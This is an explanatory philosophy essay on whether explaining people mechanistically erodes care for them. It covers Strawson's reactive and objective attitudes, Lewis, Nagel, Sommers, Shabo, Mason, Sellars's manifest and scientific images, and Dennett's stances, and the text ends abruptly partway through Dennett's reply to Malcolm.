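# Whether a mechanistic understanding of people erodes care for them

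## What the question asks

Philosophers have long asked whether explaining people in mechanical terms makes us care about them less, and psychologists have more recently tried to answer parts of the question by experiment. Mechanistic understanding means explaining or predicting a person by parts and causes (genes, neurons, physics) without appeal to reasons or feelings. Some philosophers hold that it displaces care. Others think that care is unaffected, and a tradition going back to early Buddhism holds that analyzing the self into parts makes people care more. The dispute mixes the factual question of how care changes when people come to see others this way with the question of how it ought to change if the mechanistic picture is true.

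Suppose a woman lost her job this morning and is crying at her kitchen table. A friend who walks in would describe her as a person, and say she is crying because the firm dropped her after eleven years, the rent is due on the first, and she has not yet told her son. The friend can respond to these reasons, for example by pointing out that the woman has savings or agreeing that the firm behaved badly.

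A neurologist could describe the same half hour as a state of a brain. *Pathologic tearfulness after limbic encephalitis* is a study of patients who weep abnormally after an inflammation of the brain. In its model, regions that process emotional stimuli and their context act on "induction" sites, including the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and activity in those sites triggers crying. Autonomic nerves then drive the tear gland. Most of these nerves, according to *The Role of Neuropeptides in Pathogenesis of Dry Dye*, belong to the parasympathetic system, which controls much of the body's automatic maintenance.

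In a physical description of the scene, ions cross membranes, water follows them, and a salty film thickens along an eyelid until its weight overcomes surface tension and a drop runs down. This description includes neither the woman nor the rent. A biological description falls somewhere between this and the friend's account, because biologists also say what tears are for. *Non-targeted Metabolomics Analysis Reveals Distinct Metabolic Profiles*, a chemical comparison of happy and unhappy tears, distinguishes the tears that keep the cornea wet and the tears that wash out grit from emotional tears, which do nothing for the eye and instead express a need for help. So even a fairly dry account of her crying can mention the friend, or at least someone in the friend's position.

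### The parts of care

The word "care" covers feeling with someone, feeling for them, and treating their good as mattering for its own sake. It includes four things that need separate names, because one can increase or decrease without the others.

Empathy can mean sharing another person's feeling or understanding it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, sharing a feeling counts as empathy proper only if the person sharing it knows whose feeling it is. If the woman's son comes home and turns gloomy without knowing why, he has caught her mood, which the entry calls emotional contagion. Understanding a feeling may not involve sharing it. Someone who knows what depression is, and knows that an acquaintance has the diagnosis, can infer that she is sad, and some psychologists would count the inference as "cognitive empathy". Mechanistic knowledge could therefore help a doctor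 understand a patient's feelings without helping the doctor share them, and could even make sharing them harder.

Compassion is warmth and concern for someone who suffers, with a wish to help. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, a trial of app-based training, contrasts empathy, which is feeling *with* a person, with compassion, which is feeling *for* one. Psychologists also call compassion empathic concern or sympathy, and some philosophers reserve the word "compassion" for serious misfortunes. Compassion does not need empathy. A neighbour may be concerned about a woman in trouble and bring her supper without feeling sad himself. Nor does empathy guarantee compassion. The woman's sister may take on so much of her misery over the phone that she has to hang up to deal with her own discomfort. Researchers call this personal or empathic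 distress, and they suspect it causes some of the burnout among health workers. Brain studies also find different neural activity behind empathy and compassion, according to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, a review of research on training social abilities.

Moral concern means treating someone's good as mattering for its own sake, and it does not require any feeling. A legislator who votes for better unemployment pay may do more for an unemployed woman than a neighbour who is moved when she cries, even though the legislator has never heard of her and feels nothing for her.

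The odd member of the family is what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes. These are responses to the good or ill will that others show us, such as gratitude, resentment and hurt feelings, and several of them are not warm. They count as part of care because people direct them at someone whose regard matters to them, and hardly anyone resents an object such as a thermostat. Suppose the woman snaps at her friend for coming in. The friend may feel hurt. If she tells herself that this is only the shock, the hurt goes and the tenderness probably grows. A small causal explanation has then removed one part of care and strengthened another, and a single score for "care" would hide both changes. Strawson called the more distant way of seeing a person the objective attitude. According to The Open University's summary, he thought it appropriate towards people whose condition makes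 them less than fully responsible, such as children and addicts.

These responses tend to occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funeral for a friend's child, where within a minute a mourner may catch the sadness in the room, imagine what the parents feel, feel sorry for them, and worry about work at home. This makes the responses hard to measure separately, and early researchers mostly did not try. A report that "empathy fell" in some group therefore means little unless the reader knows which questions the researchers asked.

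### Three kinds of mechanistic understanding

The most common kind is a general belief that all behaviour has physical causes. A person can hold this belief without being able to explain any particular behaviour. The friend may be certain that all crying has a sufficient cause in the nervous system and know no more about this woman's amygdala than someone who doubts it.

Explaining a particular act by its physical causes is much harder, and clear examples are rare. *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani, Damier and colleagues, 1999) describes one from a Paris hospital, where surgeons had implanted electrodes in the brain of a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease. When the doctors tested the contacts one at a time, current through the lowest one on the left brought a look of profound sadness to her face within five seconds. She leaned to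 one side, began to cry, and told them that she felt worthless and did not want to live. Her despair was gone less than 90 seconds after they switched the current off. For the next five minutes she laughed, joked and playfully pulled the examiner's tie, and afterwards she remembered the whole episode.

She had no history of depression. With her consent, the team repeated the test on two successive days without telling her whether the current was real. Real current brought the despair back both times, and pretending to switch it on had no effect. The contact lay 2 mm below the spot where stimulation relieved her Parkinson's symptoms.

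While the current ran, she talked as if she had reasons to be sad. Asked why she was sad, she said among other things, "I'm crying over myself, of course." But nothing in her life that day belongs in the explanation, because without the current she would not have been crying. Something in the brain of the woman at the kitchen table causes her tears too, but she would not be crying if the firm had kept her on, so a good explanation of her tears has to include the lost job. Depending on the details of the case, an explanation by physical causes can be compatible with a person's reasons or show that those reasons played no part.

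The Paris report concerns one patient, and none of the 19 others whom the centre treated in this way reacted as she did. Bejjani and colleagues could start and stop her despair, but they could not identify the network of neurons involved. They ruled out some pathways that were too far from the electrode, and suggested that the current had acted on neurons that run from the substantia nigra (a small structure deep in the brain) to the thalamus.

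Prediction and control are therefore a further kind of mechanistic understanding, and they can be better or worse than our ability to explain. A doctor who gives the woman at the table a sedative can predict that her sobbing will ease without having any view on why she sobs. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) develops an extreme example, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee each movement of his fingers on the telephone and each vibration of his vocal cords, but they never think of him as wanting or believing anything.

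People predict one another by taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance. They treat the other person as a rational agent, work out what she should believe and want given her situation, and expect her to act on it. In his example, a woman's husband phones to say he is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine in it. A Martian who predicted from physics alone would have to calculate every bend and braking manoeuvre on the road to reach the same forecast. A friend who guesses that someone will avoid walking past the office this week is also using the intentional stance. Predicting people well therefore doesn't show that the predictor sees them mechanistically. A prediction is mechanistic when it leaves out beliefs and feelings, and nobody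 has yet predicted a whole human life that way.

These differences limit what any one body of evidence can show. Experiments that weaken people's confidence in free will change a general belief, while telling someone that her brother's depression comes from his genes gives her a particular explanation, usually a crude one. Complete prediction exists only in thought experiments and conjectures about future machines, so the claim that it would destroy care has to rest on argument.

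### Three things "erode" can mean

Care can weaken as a feeling. A job centre clerk who has seen forty distressed people this week may feel very little for a woman who comes in next, for reasons that have nothing to do with her situation. Researchers can roughly track this psychological change through questionnaires, donations and observed behaviour.

Care can also lose its justification. Suppose the friend learns that the woman resigned to take a better job and is faking tears to borrow money. The friend's sorrow for her is no longer justified, although it may take a while to fade. A physical explanation sometimes has the same effect. After a stroke, or in motor neurone disease, damage to the circuits that control emotional expression can make people cry, and *Pathological Crying and Laughing in Motor Neuron Disease* notes that how well the crying matches the patient's mood varies from case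 to case. If the woman at the table had this condition and felt cheerful, sorrow over her supposed grief would be a mistake because she was not sad, whatever the physical cause of her tears. The Paris patient's tears had an even plainer physical cause, but she was in despair while they lasted, so the doctors who knew the cause had good reason to switch the current off.

Care can also turn out to be for someone or something that does not exist. Someone who has written for years to an unhappy pen friend may discover that a swindler invented her. The affection may be as strong as ever, and it was reasonable on the evidence, but the friend never existed. For mechanistic understanding to have this effect on care for the woman in the kitchen, it would have to show that her sadness, or the woman herself, does not exist. Philosophers call that elimination. Reduction explains what sadness consists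 in without denying that it exists, much as chemistry explains what water is. The Martian example alone is not enough to establish elimination. Dennett argues that if the Martians failed to see beliefs and desires, they would miss a pattern that is objectively there, since countless different finger movements would have placed the same order for the same shares.

Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for another. If half the participants in an experiment read the friend's account of the kitchen and half read the neurologist's, and the neurologist's readers gave less money to help the woman, their feeling for her would have weakened. They would not necessarily have noticed a reason to give less, because the talk of brain regions may simply have drawn their attention away from her. If a philosopher proved that nobody deserves blame, because every act has causes outside the agent's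 control, the woman's resentment of her manager would lose its justification, though she might go on resenting him for twenty years. Compassion for her would be neither weaker nor less justified, because the friend never thought she had to deserve comfort. A proof that nothing in physics corresponds to the word "sadness" would leave open what anyone in that kitchen will feel.

### The three answers, and where they part

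On the view that explanation **displaces** care, seeing the woman's tears as the output of a mechanism replaces relating to her, and the more fully we explain them, the less we can relate to her.

On the view that mechanistic understanding and care **coexist**, explaining a person's behavior by its causes answers a different question from explaining it by her reasons, and someone who knew everything about her neurons would have as much reason as before to care for her.

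On the view that explanation widens care, people's concern stays narrow because they believe that each self is separate and self-made, and a person who gives up that belief will feel for people she once overlooked.

Part of the disagreement comes from attending to different parts of care. Defenders of displacement tend to have reactive attitudes in mind, while defenders of widening are often glad to see resentment go and talk about compassion. But the views also conflict on narrower questions:

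- What sets off concern for another person, and whether seeing someone as a mechanism can switch it off. In the essay *Social drives 1*, a gut sense of the other person as an automaton is one of five ways in which sympathy can fail to start.
- Whether medical students lose empathy as they learn how bodies work, and if they do, whether the knowledge is to blame or the conditions of the training.
- Whether a biological explanation of mental illness makes the public, and clinicians, kinder to patients or more distant from them.
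- What people do when they doubt free will or the existence of a lasting self, as against what philosophers expect them to do.
- Whether learning that one's own caring came from natural selection, or from upbringing, gives one a reason to care less.
- What becomes of a value when a better theory of the world no longer contains the thing that was valued.
- Whether an artificial agent built on human social instincts, the inborn reactions that *Neuroscience of human social instincts* places upstream of compassion, friendship and spite, would still care about people once it could predict them as well as the Martians do.

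## The view that explaining people displaces relating to them

People who think that explanation displaces care usually borrow their terms from Strawson, who disagreed with them. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture to the British Academy, he asked whether gratitude, resentment and love between adults would survive if people came to believe in determinism, which is roughly the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including what people do. Strawson said he did not know exactly what the thesis was, but thought he could answer the question anyway.

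Other philosophers were mostly arguing about punishment. Those Strawson called pessimists held that nobody would deserve blame if determinism were true. The optimists answered that blame and punishment would still be worth keeping because they influence behaviour in useful ways. Strawson thought the pessimists had good reason to recoil from that answer, because it turns blame into a technique for managing people. But he thought they were wrong to suppose that only the falsity of determinism could supply what the optimists had left out. He looked for it in ordinary dealings between people, which fewer philosophers had argued about.

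### Excuses and exemptions

If a man steps on a woman's hand, it may hurt just as much whether he was trying to help her or despises her, but she will resent the contempt in a way she would not resent the accident. Sometimes the ill will behind an action is nearly the whole injury, as in a deliberate snub. Likewise, she will be grateful for a benefit he meant her to have, but not for one that came her way while he was pursuing some other plan. Strawson counts resentment and gratitude among the "reactive attitudes".

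These responses rest on a demand that the people we deal with show us some regard, more from a spouse than from a stranger on a train. We feel resentment when we think someone has flouted that demand. We also make it on behalf of others, which is why we can feel moral indignation, and accept that it applies to us, which is why we can feel guilt. If the friend in the kitchen is angry with the firm for dropping the woman after eleven years, she is feeling moral indignation.

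Resentment can go away for different reasons. Suppose the woman at the table shouts at her friend to get out because she hasn't looked up and thinks the friend is the landlord. That is an excuse, like "He was pushed" or "They left him no alternative". The friend stops resenting the shout, but she still thinks the woman owes her ordinary consideration, and she sees that the shout didn't show a lack of it. Now suppose the woman has had a severe psychotic illness for years and shouts at everyone who comes near. The friend will then change her mind about the woman more than about the shout, and will stop expecting from her what she expects from other adults. Philosophers call this an exemption. Strawson's examples include young children, people with serious mental illness and people acting from compulsion. Great strain can exempt someone too, but only for as long as he "wasn't himself".

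### The objective attitude

A person who exempts someone in this lasting way tends to take the objective attitude towards him. She sees him as somebody to manage, treat, cure or train, or perhaps just to avoid. Strawson contrasts this with the participant attitude, which a person takes when she is involved in a relationship with someone and so is open to reactive attitudes towards him. The two can mix, as when parents treat a small child partly as a person they can reproach and partly as one they are training, with the balance shifting as the child grows.

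Strawson says that the objective attitude can include repulsion, fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, anger, or the love that two adults feel for each other. He adds that if we see a person in a wholly objective way, we can fight or negotiate with him, but we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

Strawson offers little argument for that last claim. Mason supplies one in *Reactivity and Refuge*, using another case of a trodden hand. The owner of the hand could offer the man money to move his foot, describe her pain so vividly that he moves to relieve his own distress, or push him off. Any of these might free her hand, but none involves asking him to recognise that she has a right to be free of his foot. To quarrel with him, in Mason's sense, is to press that claim and expect him to comply or give reasons against it. Pressing it is useless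 with someone who cannot grasp claims at all, so with him only the other methods remain.

Strawson found it curious that people can also take the objective attitude towards adults who have nothing wrong with them, and he mentions three motives. One is policy, as when a minister planning a cigarette tax thinks of smokers as a population that responds to prices. Another is intellectual curiosity, as when a psychologist behind one-way glass watches a couple argue. The third is refuge from what he calls the strains of involvement. A man worn out by his brother's reproaches may begin to treat them as symptoms and concentrate on "how he works", because that is easier than answering them. Strawson thinks that nobody can keep this up for long with a normal adult. If the strain continues, the man will have to do something else, such as break with his brother.

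### The argument for displacement

A defender of displacement can use these terms to put the case like this:

1. The more completely one person explains another's behaviour by its causes, the more she tends to take the objective attitude towards him.
2. While she takes the objective attitude towards him, she cannot love him as one adult loves another, or be grateful to him, resent him or forgive him.
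3. So the more completely people explain one another, the less they will love one another in this mutual way, or feel gratitude, resentment and forgiveness.

Strawson accepts premise 2, which is his own account of the objective attitude. He denies premise 1, that explaining people leads us to adopt that attitude, and so he rejects the conclusion.

The best-known case for premise 1 is older than his lecture. C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that when people analyse a thing in order to master it, they suspend their judgements about its value and then find it hard to recover them. In his examples, the stars stopped being divine as astronomy advanced, nobody sees a tree as a dryad, or even as beautiful, while sawing it into beams, and students have to overcome something in themselves before they can cut up a corpse. Lewis thought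 that human beings would be the last thing to be analysed and mastered in this way. A few people, whom he called the Conditioners, would learn to shape everyone else's character scientifically, but by then they would have explained away every value that might have guided them.

Lewis's examples persuasively describe a habit of mind, but in most of them people use or cut the thing as well as explain it. A botanist who knows how sap rises in an oak can still find the tree beautiful, and more easily than someone sawing it down. Lewis partly conceded this at the end of the book, where he hoped for a reformed science that could explain things without explaining them away. That hope makes sense only if explanation by itself does not do the damage.

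The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a version of this view in his essay *Moral Luck*, in a passage that Sommers (2007) quotes at the start of *The Objective Attitude*. Nagel traces the outside influences on what someone did, first on the consequences of his act, then on his character, and finally on the choice itself. In the end, Nagel writes, nothing is left to ascribe to a responsible self, and we are left with a stretch of events that we can deplore or celebrate but cannot blame or praise.

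Everyday experience seems to support this view. Someone who learns that the office bully had a violent father often resents him less. Strawson lists "peculiarly unfortunate in his formative circumstances" among the descriptions that tend to prompt the objective attitude. If knowing a little of a person's history has this effect, a defender of displacement can reasonably ask what knowing all of it would do.

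### Why Strawson rejects it

Strawson's main reason is that we stop expecting ordinary consideration from someone because he lacks some capacity that ordinary relationships require, not because his behavior has causes. He may be deluded, for example, or act on purposes he is unaware of. Determinism could not show that everyone lacks such a capacity, because if it is true, it is true of the sane and the deluded alike and so cannot distinguish them. Strawson says that no coherent thesis could imply that abnormality is "the universal condition".

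He supports this with two cases. A child gradually becomes someone others can hold responsible, but it would be grotesque to describe this as a gradual escape from causation. Similarly, a psychoanalyst suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient to help the patient reach a point where nobody needs to suspend them. If the analyst suspended them because neurotic behaviour has causes, successful treatment would have to produce behaviour without causes, and nobody thinks it does.

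The Paris patient whose despair was caused by an electrode fits this account well. Anyone trying to argue her out of it would have stopped after learning about the current. But a friend can still talk to the woman at the kitchen table about her lost job, even though her tears also have causes in her brain.

The office bully is a harder case for Strawson. His father's violence may not have impaired any of his capacities, and he may understand well what his colleagues are entitled to expect of him. Yet their resentment fades when they learn about the violence. Strawson might say that they are responding to how unusual his misfortune was, since he wrote "peculiarly unfortunate". A defender of displacement will answer that the rest of us differ from the bully only in having had other causes, and that it is hard to see why unusual causes should soften resentment when ordinary ones don't. Strawson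 could also say that the colleagues still hold the bully to account but now pity him as well. That is often true, and when it is, their knowledge has added to their care for him without making them take the objective attitude toward him.

Strawson's other reason is that people are too deeply committed to personal relationships for a theory to dislodge that commitment. He grants that everyone could, without contradiction, take the objective attitude towards everyone else. But he thinks this is "practically inconceivable" for creatures like us, because people could not sustain the isolation it would involve. When asked whether it would still be rational to change, he replies that the commitment is part of the framework of human life and is not open to review as particular cases of resentment are. If people could choose, they would have to weigh what human life would gain and lose, and the truth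 of determinism would not bear on the choice. In a footnote he allows that someone who saw others only objectively might be nearer to being a purely rational creature, but adds that it would not necessarily be rational to become one.

Sommers disputes the claim about depth with a story. Joshua grows up as an Orthodox Jew in Brooklyn, as sure of God as he is that he is breathing. He agrees to exchange books with an atheist friend. The first, by Richard Dawkins, doesn't persuade him, but he keeps reading, and a few years later he notices that he has become less certain without deciding to. He weighs the arguments, concludes that a personal God is implausible, and changes how he lives, though he still goes to synagogue now and then and feels guilty for not fasting on Yom Kippur. Sommers, who says his own father went through something similar, thinks belief in moral responsibility could fade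 in the same way. He considers this a better comparison than Strawson's, which was with our trust in induction, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. He argues that nobody has given people a good reason to think induction is mistaken, whereas there are serious arguments against moral responsibility.

One life story cannot show how most people would respond, and losing one's faith may be easier than losing the disposition to feel hurt by one's sister. Sommers expects the commitment to weaken but doubts that many people would lose it altogether. Strawson, at the end of his lecture, says greater understanding of these attitudes is unlikely to make them disappear totally, and he welcomes the prospect that psychology might modify them. Both positions are compatible with a gradual weakening, which is what most people mean by erosion. Experiments in which psychologists have tried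 to weaken people's belief in free will could help show whether it happens.

If Strawson's argument rested only on whether people can give up the reactive attitudes, those experiments could undermine it. Hieronymi (2020), in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, argues that readers have misunderstood Strawson on this point. On the usual interpretation, he claims that people cannot abandon these attitudes, much as they cannot remember everything they hear. On another, he makes the conceptual argument that nobody can defend or attack a whole practice using notions that exist only within it. Strawson twice accuses his opponent of a kind of contradiction, and Hieronymi objects that neither interpretation would lead a reader to expect this.

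His remark that abnormality cannot be universal is easiest to understand this way. To exempt someone is to judge that he cannot take part in relationships as people ordinarily conduct them. If science discovered a limitation that everybody shares, ordinary relationships would always have been relationships between people with that limitation, so it could not exempt anyone from them. On this reading, the argument defends the reactive attitudes as justified and does not depend on how stubborn human feelings are. People who learn a great deal of neuroscience might still feel these attitudes less, perhaps by making the mistake that Strawson warned against.

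### Whether love survives the objective attitude

Sommers accepts something close to premise 1. He thinks that anyone who stops believing in moral responsibility should see everyone objectively, himself included. But he denies that this would have the dismal consequences other philosophers predict, and he argues mainly against Susan Wolf. Wolf imagined a world where everyone always takes the objective attitude and people choose their friends as they now choose furniture or hobbies, for a suitable mixture of pleasure and convenience. She observed that people can grow strongly attached to a piano, but said that the words "friendship" and "love" would sound hollow in a world without admiration, respect or gratitude.

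Sommers replies that a human being seen as a natural thing is still a human being, and that nobody appreciates a witty friend the way they appreciate a piano. He describes a woman called Sally who no longer believes in moral responsibility. If a thief empties her house, she may be furious and grieve for her honeymoon photographs, but on reflection she thinks resenting him makes no more sense than resenting a tree that falls on the roof. If a stranger drives over to return her lost wallet, Sally does not think the woman deserves credit for her kindness, since luck made her kind, but she can still delight in the gesture and in the stranger.

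He treats love the same way. Some philosophers say that love must be freely given, and that it would be disturbing to learn that a husband's love was the inevitable product of his childhood. Sommers answers that people know their dogs love them because breeders selected dogs for attachment and because the owners feed and walk them, yet nobody concludes that the dog's affection is fake. Love between adults is far more complicated, he says, but the complications come from what people are like and what they have been through together, and he sees no need to add moral responsibility to the explanation.

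Derk Pereboom, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), also denies that anyone deserves blame and thinks that love would survive the loss of resentment, but his reasoning is different. According to Shabo (2012), in *Incompatibilism and Personal Relationships*, Pereboom does not think that giving up resentment commits anyone to the objective attitude, since other feelings could keep people involved with one another. He is therefore objecting to Strawson's link between resentment and personal relationships, not showing that someone who took the objective attitude could still love.

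Shabo's answer to Sommers begins with a psychiatrist treating a severely disturbed patient. She listens to him with great interest, but if he says something that would offend her coming from a colleague, she attributes it to the illness and is careful not to take it personally. For Shabo, taking a remark personally means minding what it reveals about the other person's attitude to oneself, apart from what it means for one's interests. Shabo then describes a man who admires his partner and cares a good deal about her welfare, but no longer much minds whether she loves or loathes him. He also describes a woman who would be content for her partner to despise her so long as he acted perfectly as if he loved her. Most readers will agree with Shabo that neither loves their partner in the way adult lovers do.

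Shabo concludes from these cases that mutual love and mature friendship require people to care "in an essentially personal way" about how the other treats them, and that nobody who is immune to hurt can care like this. He then asks whether Sally would be hurt if a close friend betrayed her trust. If she would, she does not have the attitude Strawson described, and if she would not, her friendships lack something essential.

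Sommers would surely want Sally to be hurt, since he says that human relationships bring the deepest disappointments as well as the greatest rewards. That answer makes his account of love believable, but it also exposes a weakness in the argument for displacement. "The objective attitude" can mean believing that people are natural things who never deserve blame. A thorough causal explanation might well lead someone to believe that, but a person who believes it can still love and be hurt. It can also mean treating people as cases and being unaffected by what they think of you. That attitude is incompatible with love, but causal explanation doesn't require it. The argument needs a single attitude that explanation produces and that rules out love, and neither meaning describes one.

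Sally's beliefs threaten resentment more than love, because they count directly against resentment. Shabo tries to extend his argument to protect it. He argues that people who remain open to hurt have little control over whether the hurt turns into resentment, especially when someone close to them has been spiteful or disloyal. He admits that this is an empirical claim and that his case for it is inconclusive, but says he is happy to bet on it. He notes that even if he is right, resentment might be both inescapable and unjustified.

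Mason considers how the objective attitude affects the person it is directed at. Her example comes from a 1954 novel by Alberto Moravia, which Jean-Luc Godard later filmed as *Le Mépris*. Camille believes that her husband Paul has tried to trade sex with her for professional advancement, and she begins to treat him with contempt. Mason thinks this contempt is a reactive attitude, because Camille still expects better of Paul and wants him to see for himself what he has done. Mason then changes the story so that Paul knows exactly what he is doing and answers every question about his motives with some petty cruelty. Camille cannot leave yet and cannot bear to go on minding, so she retreats into the objective attitude.

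Paul has escaped Camille's reproaches, but Mason argues that he has also lost what she calls authorial power, the power to give one's behaviour a personal meaning for someone else. Like the power to convince, it depends on the other person being receptive. Paul can still disappoint Camille or make her sad, but on Mason's account he can no longer wrong her, even when what he does to her is wrong. Some readers will doubt that a wife can stop being wronged by ceasing to mind. They can nevertheless accept that Paul can no longer reach her, since an apology would only give her more behaviour to observe.

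Mason uses the same idea against those who would replace resentment with sadness. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon wrote that if a friend told cruel jokes about him, he might just feel sad. For Mason, a person who is only sad dwells on an unfortunate outcome, whereas a person who resents the jokes reproaches the friend for breaking faith with him. Mason regards the sadness and disappointment that Pereboom would put in place of resentment as versions of the objective attitude with some emotion added. She says the same of unconditional love, because such love does not depend on what the other person does.

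She is equally firm that taking the objective attitude toward people does not turn them into things. Camille still has to treat Paul decently and to give weight to what he wants. A severely ill person who cannot understand claims can still have rights, and others can be indignant when someone violates them.

### What a defender of erosion can still claim

The case of Camille and Paul is good evidence that the objective attitude is bad for a marriage, but it does not support the premise that explanation causes that attitude. Camille withdrew because Paul was cruel, without having or needing a theory of his behaviour.

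A defender of displacement has a stronger case if they start with the man who studied how his brother works as a refuge from him. Suppose a husband has read widely about stress hormones and the after-effects of a difficult childhood. When his wife tells him that he humiliated her in front of her colleagues, he thinks about her cortisol and her mother. Everything he thinks may be true. The explanations did not force him to stop listening, and he may have turned to them because he wanted to stop. But they make the retreat easier and more respectable than sulking would, and he can use them every time she complains. This version of the claim is about what people do with particular explanations in particular relationships, so Strawson's point that determinism exempts nobody does not count against it. We cannot settle by argument how often this happens.

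The husband risks losing the mutual part of care: being grateful to his wife, being answerable to her, and quarrelling and making up with her. No one, including Strawson, claims that his pity for her is at risk. Sommers even expects compassion to grow when people stop thinking that others deserve what happens to them. Pity and good treatment may be most of what matters for a patient on a ward, whose doctor may never have been a friend, provided that the detachment doctors learn in training does not remove the pity. The wife may get sympathy, patience, and help finding a good therapist from her husband, but she still has no answer to her complaint about what he said in front of her colleagues.

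## The view that personal and physical descriptions coexist

The husband who thinks about his wife's cortisol while she complains has two descriptions of her that may both be true. One is about her hormones, and the other is about what he said in front of her colleagues and how much it hurt her. Philosophers who think mechanistic understanding and care coexist hold that nothing he learns about the hormones gives him a reason to ignore the complaint. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Daniel Dennett each worked out how both descriptions could be true of one person.

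### The manifest and scientific images

Sellars, in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), calls the world as people ordinarily understand it the manifest image. It contains persons, animals, simpler living things, and material things such as rivers and stones. It can include careful research, such as a survey showing that people who lose their jobs sleep badly, because the survey only correlates things that people can observe or report. The scientific image begins where researchers explain what they can observe by supposing that unobservable things exist, such as particles and fields. A physicist, a biochemist and a physiologist each have their own picture of a human being, and Sellars supposes that these will one day combine into a picture of a complex physical system.

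Persons are the primary objects of the manifest image, and Sellars explains why with a partly imaginary history in which people at first thought of everything as a person. If the wind blew down a house, they thought it had either decided to do so or acted thoughtlessly, and that it might have been persuaded not to. Over time, people stopped thinking of things like the wind this way. Someone who fears the scientific image, as C. S. Lewis did, will expect people to lose their status as persons too. Sellars mentions the claim that science is "depersonalizing" persons, but says in passing that he thinks it is mistaken.

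Sellars may not be entitled to say this, because each image is supposed to be complete. Scientists hope to explain everything that happens, including why the manifest image works so well in daily life. Defenders of the manifest image answer that physicists get their evidence from dials and laboratory benches, so they cannot reject the world of dials and benches without undermining that evidence. Sellars thinks this shows only where science has to start. An astronomer may begin from the observation that the sun rises and end by concluding that it doesn't. Sellars sides with the scientific image about what exists. But he also thinks that being human consists partly in conceiving of oneself in terms of the manifest image, so there would be no human beings if nothing in that image survived.

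Sellars therefore asks which parts of a person could survive, starting with thoughts. Suppose we follow a chess game by telegraph. We can know that White has moved a pawn without knowing what the pawn is made of or even its shape, because we think of the pieces only in terms of their roles in the game. He argues that we think of thoughts in the same way, as inner events that play a role like that of speech. If neural events turn out to play that role, thoughts survive as neural events.

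Sensations are harder, because we think of them in terms of their quality. A ladder can consist of pieces of wood that are not ladders, since being a ladder is only a matter of how the pieces are shaped and joined. But a pink ice cube looks pink in every part, however small, and it is hard to see how colourless particles could add up to that. Saying that the pink exists only in the perceiver's sensation does not remove the difficulty, because brain tissue divides into neurons, and no part of a neuron is a patch of pink. Sellars could only suggest that a future physics, not based on particles, might have room for such qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits him with recognising early what philosophers now call the hard problem of consciousness.

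### Joining persons to the scientific image

Sellars thinks that even if science could account for sensations, it would still have to account for persons as beings who have duties and can fail in them. He denies that the vocabulary of physics could define persons in this sense, however complicated the definition. Instead, he proposes to join the language of persons to the scientific image.

Sellars's reason is that when we call something a person, we do more than describe it. We also think of it as bound to us by rights and duties, and so as a member of a community. A community's principles are intentions that its members share, of the form "we shall do this in circumstances like these". Someone who thinks "we shall not let a neighbour go hungry" is rehearsing an intention, not classifying the neighbour or predicting what anyone will do. An intention cannot contradict a description in the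 way that another description can. The friend in the kitchen can think "we shall see that she sleeps tonight" and use everything the neurologist knows about sleep to carry it out. This is roughly what Sellars means by joining, since he wants us to state our circumstances and actions in scientific terms while the intentions remain ours.

Sellars argues for only part of this view and hopes for the rest. Intending differs from describing, so a complete description of the woman would not contradict the friend's commitment to her. But Sellars says that one can prove conclusively that physics could never define persons, and then offers only clues to the proof. He also says that a proper defence of his solution would take a whole book, and that for now people can join the two images only in imagination.

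A larger gap concerns whom the "we" includes. Someone who knows all the physics can consistently keep saying "we", but he can also consistently apply it to fewer people. Slaveholders could leave out the people they enslaved without making any mistake about physiology. For Sellars, a person's widest community consists of everyone with whom she can have meaningful discourse. He admits dolphins and Martians on those terms, but a newborn baby and a man with advanced dementia seem to fall outside, and people care about both. His account therefore fits mutual care, which the husband was neglecting, better than it fits compassion.

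deVries (2012), in *Ontology and the Completeness of Sellars's Two Images*, makes the argument stronger. He thinks the word "joining" misleads, because it suggests that scientists could complete their picture of the world first and add persons afterwards. Science is something that people do. Researchers hold one another to standards of experimental design and inference, and blame colleagues who invent data. If they gave up the idea of persons who answer to standards, they would also give up the idea of a valid result, and with it any claim to have shown that persons do not exist.

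deVries also separates two uses of the language of intention. A neurologist can report that the husband intends to make things right with his wife, and perhaps the report has a scientific equivalent. But only the husband can express the intention by telling her "I will make it right", and no report by a third party does the same job. Here the coexistence view has more than hope on its side. Its limit is that researchers could treat each other as answerable persons while treating their patients as specimens. That would be wrong, but the logic of scientific inquiry does not forbid it.

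### Why one explanation need not cancel another

Norman Malcolm opposes this view in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). Suppose a man climbs a ladder because he wants to fetch his hat from the roof, and neurophysiologists could show that earlier states of his nervous system were enough to produce every movement of his limbs. Malcolm argues that the man would then have climbed the ladder in exactly the same way even if he had not wanted his hat, so his wanting it explains nothing. He compares him to a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric motor opens the door. That man meant to open the door and thinks he did, but the motor opened it.

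Dennett answers in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973) by distinguishing three ways of predicting what something will do. His example is a chess-playing computer. An engineer taking the physical stance traces the electrical changes through the circuits from one move to the next. A programmer taking the design stance predicts the reply from the program, assuming that nothing is broken. An opponent taking the intentional stance expects the move a sensible player would make. In practice, people take the physical stance mainly when something has gone wrong, as when they say the machine won't reply because it isn't plugged in.

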